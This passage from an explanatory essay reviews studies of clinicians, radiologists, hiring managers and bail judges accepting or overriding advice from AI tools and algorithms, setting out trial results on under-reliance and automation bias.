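The same panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, compared the two groups without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After coaching began, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In the month before the coaching, diagnostic and treatment errors fell by only 6% and 4%, and both reductions could have been due to chance. This suggests the advice helped only when clinicians acted on it, although Penda also improved the tool during that first month.

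These are large effects for such a cheap tool, but the evidence has weaknesses. Two physicians reading the same notes agreed only modestly on whether there was an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which may have made their care look better. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

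Penda's safety reports describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear reliably and the software did not yet record acknowledgements, so nobody knows whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it. In three other cases, one of which involved a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy, the tool itself missed the problem.

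In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. Their trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 and used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed each patient for 14 days. Treatment failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

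Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. The raw and adjusted results can differ in this way because the groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585.

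Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. They also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached clinicians heavily in the earlier study.

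As in the first study, the notes improved. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and documentation of clinicians who had AI Consult, with odds ratios of about 1.7. But the trial found no difference in how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition.

### Which decisions were unjustified?

Agweyu and colleagues also had a panel of Kenyan family physicians review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 alerts, mostly so in 424, neutral in 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31 and clearly so in 11. The paper's flow diagram shows what clinicians did with each kind of advice.

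| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

Clinicians rejected outright 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they fully followed 21% of the unsafe advice and 20% of the safe advice, which suggests no such ability.

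The result depends on how we count advice that clinicians partly followed. If we count it as followed, their retention rate was 78% and their catch rate was 40%. If we count it as overridden, the rates were 20% and 79%, about what clinicians would have achieved by picking alerts to follow at random. Both catch rates are rough because they rest on only 42 unsafe alerts.

The panel then judged whether each clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice was clinically justified.

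| Clinician's decision | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 284 | 716 |

The panel considered only 28.4% of the decisions justified. In 701 of the 716 it considered unjustified, the clinician had followed the advice only partly or not at all; in the other 15, the clinician had followed it in full. The panel approved of 18 of the 232 outright overrides (8%), whereas reviewers in most studies of medication alerts approved of more than half of overrides.

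Taken at face value, this is severe under-reliance, though the problem may have been less serious than it looks. Even if all 18 approved overrides concerned safe advice, clinicians were wrong to reject at least 188 of the 206 safe suggestions they dismissed. But advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. For example, asking a few more questions about a patient's history is rarely harmful but often changes nothing. In more than two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, clinicians followed part of the advice, and a clinician who acts on two suggestions out of three may have picked the two that mattered.

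The patients' outcomes also make it unlikely that most of these decisions were serious mistakes. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so few of the unjustified decisions can have caused harm that the trial could detect. Some harm may have appeared after the 14 days, particularly from untreated long-term conditions.

### Choosing between useful and unhelpful recommendations

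The Kenyan studies did not record what each clinician would have decided without the alert. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did record this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker with a three-year diploma saw each of 660 patients and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. The model was o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024, according to the study's entry in a public register of trials, the AEA RCT Registry's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*

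A physician then examined the same patient, wrote an independent plan and provided the treatment. The physician then rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because of a software error in the first weeks, the researchers used only later visits for these ratings.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after getting the model's advice, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but they had to explain each error they reported, which may have discouraged reporting. In a survey at the end, more than half agreed that the model sometimes made errors.

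The physicians were much less impressed. They found something wrong with the treatment in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only about one percentage point lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

To find out why, Abaluck and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5, to classify whether each of o1-mini's recommendations would have moved the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. o1-mini had suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the plan closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. For tests and prescriptions, about as many recommendations would have moved the plan away from the physician's (92 per 100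 patients) as towards it (86 per 100).

The health workers followed 34% of the model's recommendations. Of those they followed, 58% moved the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all the model's recommendations. Dividing the paper's averages gives the share they followed of the recommendations that moved the plan closer and of those that did not.

| Subject of the recommendation | Followed if it moved the plan towards the physician's | Followed if it moved the plan away |
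|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The overall figures, 37% and 34%, are close to what chance would produce, but the results differed clearly by type of recommendation. The health workers told good recommendations from bad fairly well when these concerned prescriptions or advice to patients, but hardly at all when they concerned tests. They may have seen little need to question an extra test because it seems harmless.

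The laboratory results support the physicians' low opinion of the extra tests. After reading the advice, the health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and only one in each group was positive. They also ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, and only one of the dropped tests would have been positive. In that case, the model's advice was sound. It was to make sure the malaria test was positive before treating the patient, but the health worker made the bad decision to delete the test and keep the malaria drug.

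The physician's plan is an imperfect standard. Screening during the study found 49 patients with anaemia, and the physicians had ordered a test for only four of them. A correct recommendation to test one of the other 45 would count as a departure from the plan. But almost all the added tests were negative, so missed cases like these justify little of the advice.

Some of the bad advice came from incomplete notes. Abaluck and colleagues combined each health worker's plan with the physician's description of the same patient's symptoms and asked the model for new advice. For tests and prescriptions, recommendations that would have moved the plan closer to the physician's rose from 86 to 98 per 100 patients, and those that would have moved it further away fell from 92 to 83. The model still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

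### Why reviewers disagreed about the same patients

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic doctors at a university and teaching hospital in Kano to review the plans for 59 of the patients. The researchers chose cases in which the on-site physician had rated the original plan as especially harmful, or in which the rating had changed a lot after the revision. Two of the academic doctors reviewed each case, again without knowing which plan was the revised one.

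| Rating of the 59 cases | Academic doctors | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's advice | 16 percentage points fewer | 4 percentage points fewer (could be chance) |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |

Part of the explanation is that the academic doctors saw only paperwork, and a plan can look thorough on paper without suiting the patient. A reviewer who reads notes can check whether a plan fits what the health worker wrote down, but not whether the health worker missed something. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the academic doctors also had the physician's notes and all the test results.

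When the researchers reviewed the cases, most of the disagreement seemed to come from cases of uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic doctors gave much more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. With more training, the academic doctors may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that treatment would work, or thought it had little to do with why the patient had come.

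The clinics' priorities may also have mattered. The researchers told the model that high blood pressure was a low priority, to be addressed only when there were signs of severe heart problems. Yet in the sample response in the paper, for a patient with a joint problem, the model first recommended rechecking and managing the patient's blood pressure. A health worker who ignored that advice would have been following the clinic's priorities, but an academic doctor might have called that a mistake.

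This disagreement affects how much we can conclude from the Kenyan results. There, too, reviewers who had not examined the patients saw clear improvements in the notes, but the patients' outcomes changed little. The panel that found 71.6% of decisions unjustified may have applied a standard closer to that of the academic doctors in Kano, so whether an override counts as an error can depend on who reviews it.

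### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Only 42 of the 1,000 Kenyan alerts were unsafe, too few to show much about how clinicians handle wrong advice. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately adding errors to the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

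Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary medical resources. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

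Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the average score on those cases fell by about 28 points.

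The doctors could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been even larger.

The trial report attributes the drop to automation bias, but no group worked without AI, so the trial can't establish how much of the drop came from flawed advice leading doctors into errors they would not have made alone. It compared doctors who got flawed advice with doctors who got good advice, and some of the gap may be the help that the first group missed.

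That help can be large. LUMS, a Pakistani university, describes another trial by the same team, in which 58 doctors scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional online resources. Some of the doctors given flawed advice may have failed on cases they would also have got wrong on their own.

Still, even after 20 hours of training, doctors did not reliably spot wrong advice. This may be harder with written cases than in real practice, since there is no patient to question or examine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with ChatGPT-5.1, found that warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

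### Which error is more common?

Clinicians made both kinds of error in these studies, but in very different proportions. The next table uses the counts from Kenya and Nigeria. For Kenya, advice is "good" if the panel rated it safe and appropriate, and "bad" if the panel rated it unsafe or inappropriate. Advice that the Kenyan clinicians partly followed counts as followed. For Nigeria, a recommendation is "good" if it moved the plan towards the physician's and "bad" if it moved the plan away. Neutral and unclear cases count towards the total but not as errors.

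| | Good advice rejected, per 100 suggestions | Bad advice followed, per 100 suggestions | Good suggestions rejected for each bad one rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, red alerts | 20.6 | 2.5 | 12.1 |
| Nigeria, all recommendations | 33.0 | 11.8 | 1.4 |
| Nigeria, laboratory tests | 20.7 | 23.8 | 0.7 |

In Kenya, clinicians rejected good advice about eight times as often as they followed bad advice. They rejected 12 good suggestions for every bad one they rejected. That would be worthwhile only if following a bad suggestion did at least 12 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is possible for a dangerous prescription but unlikely for most of what the tool flagged. For laboratory tests in Nigeria, health workers followed bad advice slightly more often than they rejected good advice, and they would have done better to reject more of the advice.

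The quality of the advice explains much of this contrast. When 92% of suggestions are good, there are few bad ones to follow, so most errors will be rejections of good advice. But the rows also differ in the model, the staff and the people who judged the advice. The Nigerian study allows a cleaner comparison between tests and prescriptions, because the same health workers used the same model for both. Following bad advice was the more common error for tests, where most recommendations were wrong, but not for prescriptions, where slightly more than half were right.

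The setting matters too. Penda's coaching roughly halved the left-in-red rate within weeks, although the company had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts. In Nigeria, the researchers told health workers that the advice might be flawed and that they should adopt only what they agreed with. The health workers also knew that a physician would treat the patient, so a wrong choice had no consequences.

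GPT-4o and o1-mini are now old models. If newer ones give better advice, clinicians who keep overriding it at the same rate will reject more good suggestions and avoid fewer bad ones. But some of the bad advice in Nigeria resulted from incomplete notes, and a newer model would have to work from the same notes.

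## What happens to correct AI findings that human readers dismiss?

In breast screening, doctors diagnose some cancers months or years after human readers dismissed a correct AI finding. In a British study with 39 months of follow-up, readers dismissed 93 AI findings in women who had cancer or later developed it. Their dismissals also spared 2,307 women without cancer a needless recall. In most studies of alerts and language models, reviewers had to judge from the records whether an override was right. In breast screening, a later diagnosis can serve as the reference judgement, although it comes slowly and can be unfair to the reader.

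### How screening programmes reach a decision

The British programme invites women for a mammogram, a breast X-ray, every three years from the age of 50. Under double reading, two specialists examine each mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most recalled women do not have cancer. If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another reader or a panel makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. Other countries use a similar step called a "consensus discussion".

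An interval cancer is found through symptoms between a clear screening result and the next appointment. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* reports that interval cancers make up about one in four breast cancers among screened women in Britain. A next-round cancer is one that readers find at the following screening.

Readers wrongly dismissed findings long before AI was introduced. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that women in Norway had higher odds of a later cancer if readers had discussed and dismissed their mammograms at consensus than if both readers had judged them negative.

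### Gains and losses at two London centres

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used mammograms taken from 45,602 women between 2011 and 2018 to compare the original pair of human readers with a pair in which a Google AI system replaced the second reader. Working in pairs, 22 specialists who could see the AI's marks then arbitrated the cases that required it under each centre's rules. Their decisions did not affect patients' care. Several of the researchers worked for Google.

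The next table shows what happened to the women the AI flagged for recall. The paper reports the number of dismissals and the 3,124 figure directly. The other totals are approximate because they are calculated from its percentages.

| Woman's outcome | AI wanted a recall | Panel dismissed it | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval cancer | 37 | 28 | 76% |
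| Next-round cancer | 68 | 52 | 76% |
| No cancer during follow-up | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The panels' retention rate was about 79% and their catch rate was 74%, but nearly all the findings they kept were cancers that the original readers had also found. The panels could barely tell the AI's early finds from its false alarms. They dismissed 76% of its correct recalls for cancers diagnosed later, about the same share as they dismissed for women who stayed free of cancer.

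The arbitration panels had the same trouble with human findings. When both first readers were human, the panels dismissed about 59% of recalls that pointed to a later cancer and about 60% of recalls for women without cancer. Early signs of cancer are evidently hard to recognise whoever points them out, although the panels dismissed a larger share of the AI's recalls.

As a result, most of the AI's advantage disappeared. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together had flagged 124 of the later cancers, while two human readers had flagged 51. After arbitration, the totals were 31 and 21.

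The panels avoided about 25 needless recalls for each correct one they dismissed (2,307 ÷ 93). With two human readers, 18% of recalled women had cancer, so the programme normally accepts between four and five needless recalls for each cancer. Accepting all 2,400 dismissed recalls would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. By the programme's usual standard, the panels were right to reject these recalls as a group, but they missed cancers because they could not pick out the 93 correct ones.

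### Why panels dismiss correct findings

Some of the 93 findings were right that the woman had cancer or would develop it, but wrong about where. The AI marks the areas it rates as suspicious, and Warren and colleagues could compare those marks with the true site of the cancer for 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place. A panel that examined the marked spot, found nothing there and dismissed the recall had judged the evidence soundly.

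The AI marked only the cancer in 24 women. In another 20 it marked the cancer along with other areas, and in the last four it marked one cancer and missed another. The false marks may have made the correct ones less convincing. The 93 dismissed cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Panels could also look at a woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 cases, compared with 51% of all cases arbitrated with AI. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, so the comparison normally helps readers reject false alarms, but it may have misled them about slow-growing cancers.

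In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in Scotland and recorded readers' reasons as they worked. When the AI recommended a recall but the human readers had decided against one, two or three senior readers reviewed the case. They dismissed 1,290 of these 1,345 cases. In 54% of the dismissals, the reason was that earlier images showed no notable change. In another 30%, the marked area looked benign.

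The senior readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the cases and recalled fewer than 1% of those. They recalled 17% of the cases that took one to two minutes. Readers spend more time on images that look suspicious, so this doesn't mean that longer reviews would have found more cancers.

### Four programmes with unfinished follow-up

In live screening, a woman has follow-up tests within weeks if the readers accept the AI's finding, but goes home without them if the readers dismiss it. Researchers therefore learn quickly how many accepted findings were cancer, but must wait years to learn how many dismissed ones were. Four live programmes have reported the first figure.

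| Programme | AI findings reviewed | Not recalled | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1,886 | 1,800 | 86 | 19 |
| Scotland | 1,345 | 1,290 | 55 | 11 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 1,138 | 48 | 11 |
| Germany | 2,233 | about 1,692 | 541 | 204 |

The third column gives an upper limit on the number of needless recalls avoided, because some of those women had cancer. In London, doctors later diagnosed cancer in about 3.4% of the women whose AI recall the panel had dismissed, not counting cancers found at the original screening. At that rate, about 43 of the 1,290 women in Scotland would later be diagnosed, about four times as many as the 11 whose cancers the extra review found. This estimate is rough because the Scottish programme used a different AI, which flagged a larger share of women.

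The Swedish figures come from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 54,991 women independently. Any of the three could send a case to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared cases flagged only by the AI with cases flagged by only one radiologist. The discussion led to a recall for 4.6% of the AI's cases and 14.2% of the radiologist's. Yet 22% of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled because of a radiologist.

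This suggests that the groups demanded stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague, and that they would have found more cancers if they had recalled more of its cases. But the 22% applies only to the women they recalled, and the 1,800 they dismissed may have included very few cancers. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's report *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as cautioning that the AI's cases may have contained signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. The researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed.

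Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) also simulated a stricter AI threshold in their Hungarian study, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*. It would have cut the findings for review from 1,186 to 457 and missed only one of the 11 known cancers, so readers would not have had to review many of the findings they dismissed.

The German study, PRAIM, used a much more selective AI prompt. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe a "safety net" that appeared only after a radiologist had called a mammogram normal that the AI rated highly suspicious. The radiologist then saw the suspicious area and could accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 prompts and rejected 1,156. About half of the accepted cases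 led to a recall, and 38% of the recalled women had cancer.

The same system labelled more than half of all mammograms "normal", and radiologists could override that label too. Among the women screened with AI support, 1,905 were recalled despite a "normal" label, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than two when a recall followed an accepted safety-net prompt. Still, the AI deciding alone would have missed those 20 cancers.

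### Wrong AI suggestions mislead readers too

If readers followed the AI more often, they would keep more correct findings but also repeat more of its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

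| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures don't apply directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI. The table also has no column for unaided reading, and the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice has the same weakness.

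Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did include unaided reading. Ten readers from the British programme judged 60 cases alone and then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers alone but 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second with the AI.

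The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases where the AI wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, readers correctly decided against a recall 21% of the time when reading alone and 39% of the time with the AI. One reason may be that the AI showed a score with each mark, and readers took low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted a recall when reading alone, but only two did with the AI.

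Another possible explanation for both changes is that AI support makes readers less willing to recall anyone. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment with 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, radiologists flagged 23 fewer cancers (295 instead of 318) and raised 69 fewer false alarms (57 instead of 126). Cancer was far more common in this experiment and the British one than in real screening, so the ratio of lost cancer findings to avoided false alarms would be very different in a clinic.

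People can also judge an image correctly but follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding what to do about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate.

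The live programmes limited this danger by having radiologists read the mammogram before seeing any of the AI's marks. But the German radiologists could see the "normal" labels in their worklists from the start.

### Could anyone have found these cancers earlier?

A later cancer diagnosis doesn't prove that a reader could have seen the cancer on the earlier screening images. In the Norwegian study *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the images of 46 women with interval cancers, knowing that each had later developed the disease. They found nothing suspicious in 41% of cases and judged only 17% to be clear misses. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a study of a Swiss programme, found no visible abnormality in 68.9% of interval cancers. Hindsight makes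 faint signs easier to see, so the share that a reader could have caught at the time is probably smaller than these reviews suggest.

Some of the AI's apparent successes are luck. In London, it flagged for recall 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. If it had picked women at random at that rate, it would have flagged about 26 of the 371 who developed cancer later. It flagged about 105, far more than chance would produce, but many of its marks were in the wrong place. A companion study of the same Google system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that the AI marked the precise site in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged.

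When follow-up is short, a correct AI finding can look like a false alarm because the cancer has not yet appeared. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that researchers who studied cancers missed by radiologists expected longer follow-up to show that some AI recalls first counted as wrong were correct. The 2,307 London recalls counted as needless may include a few of these.

Finding a cancer earlier doesn't always help the woman. Of the 204 cancers that followed accepted prompts in Germany, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never cause harm, but doctors usually can't tell which, so women may have treatment they don't need. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without it. The difference in invasive cancer was smaller, 5.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.8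 without it, and could be due to chance.

Interval cancers are a better test of whether earlier detection matters, because women with these cancers already have symptoms when they are diagnosed. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported screening and 1.76 with standard double reading. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, but it didn't test what would have happened if radiologists had dismissed fewer of the AI's findings.

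## When does a human know something the AI does not?

People often know something relevant that an AI system does not, but they override its suggestions far more often than that knowledge justifies. Economists call knowledge that the system doesn't use private information, even if it is printed on a form in front of the person. People still have to judge how much this information matters. The London arbitration panels, for example, had the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, but these may have misled the panels about slow-growing cancers.

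### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in the 1950s. A sociologist has a formula that uses facts such as age, academic subject and introversion to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Tonight it gives a 90% chance. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, and any sensible sociologist drops the prediction. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are rare, and none of the few hundred cases used to build it involved one.

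Psychologists were then arguing about whether statistics about a group could be applied to an individual. In the 1940s Gordon Allport had objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He was partly right, because one fact about a person can outweigh everything known about the group, as the broken leg does. But without such a fact, the group's rate is the best estimate available, and Meehl thought people should very seldom overrule a good formula.

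The evidence has mostly supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas as ways of combining information about a person's health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in only 6–16%. The experts did relatively worse when the information included interviews, where one might expect a human observer to notice things that a formula misses.

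Those studies compared experts with formulas. When experts can see a formula's prediction and change it, they make too many broken-leg exceptions. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that clinicians who could do this changed more right predictions to wrong ones than wrong ones to right ones.

This can happen even when an editor's doubts have some basis. Suppose an editor feels uneasy about 30% of the bad sources an AI proposes and 10% of the good ones. The unease is informative because it is three times as common with bad sources as with good ones. The table shows what happens if the AI proposes 1,000 sources and the editor deletes every one that prompts unease.

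| Share of the AI's sources that are good | Bad sources deleted | Good sources deleted | Share of deletions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| 90% | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 98% | 6 | 98 | 6% |

If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, a warning sign makes an override more likely right than wrong only when:

(share of wrong suggestions with the sign) ÷ (share of right suggestions with the sign) > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

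The ratio on the left must exceed 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time and 49 when it is right 98% of the time. A vague unease does not pass this test, but a broken leg passes easily, because the doctor can be almost certain of the fracture and hardly anyone goes to the cinema on the day they break a leg.

### Hiring managers and a job test

A manager who interviews an applicant learns things that a written test can't measure. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied how managers used that knowledge at 15 firms hiring for one kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred.

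The test was useful. Workers hired after the firms adopted it stayed about 25% longer. The median worker in this job left after 99 days, and several weeks of that time could be paid training.

Managers made an exception each time they hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. The researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made. For instance, a manager with five green, three yellow and two red applicants might hire one green and one yellow. The yellow applicant was hired over four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring both reds would have made 16, so the exception rate is 25%. The managers' actual average was 22%.

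Managers did not seem to make exceptions only when they knew something important, because those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6% shorter stay for the workers hired, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. At the firms that measured output per hour, there was no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

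Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and a firm hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate is too noisy to support a firm conclusion. The evidence against hiring reds ahead of greens or yellows is therefore stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows ahead of greens.

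The data record hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look like someone who ignored the test. The main result still held when the sample included only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant declined.

The job was also simple, and the managers had little chance to learn from their mistakes because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. The paper cites other research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that CVs and numerical measures had missed. An editor's work is closer to that of these reviewers.

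### A few bail judges beat the algorithm

American bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. A risk tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

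These overrides are hard to score. A detained defendant can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside, so nobody finds out whether detention was necessary. A judge may also override the tool just because they are more lenient than its designers, which isn't evidence of skill or a lack of it.

To account for differences in leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have got into trouble if the city had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those people had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Those judges' defendants show roughly what would happen if everyone below that score went free, and the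 researchers extrapolated from nearly everyone to everyone.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance, and 90% did worse than the tool. The other 10% beat it, so at least a few judges had useful information and knew how to use it.

Strong and weak judges overrode the tool about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and records, so the override rate would not have identified the strong ones. The two groups also had similar years of experience, but the strong judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

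Angelova and colleagues think the difference between strong and weak judges lay in how they used information that the tool ignored. All the judges could read a report on each defendant, with facts such as a detailed description of the charges, where the person lived and any warnings from the pretrial officer. Weak judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officer's warnings, which predict a good deal. In a survey, weak judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while strong judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money.

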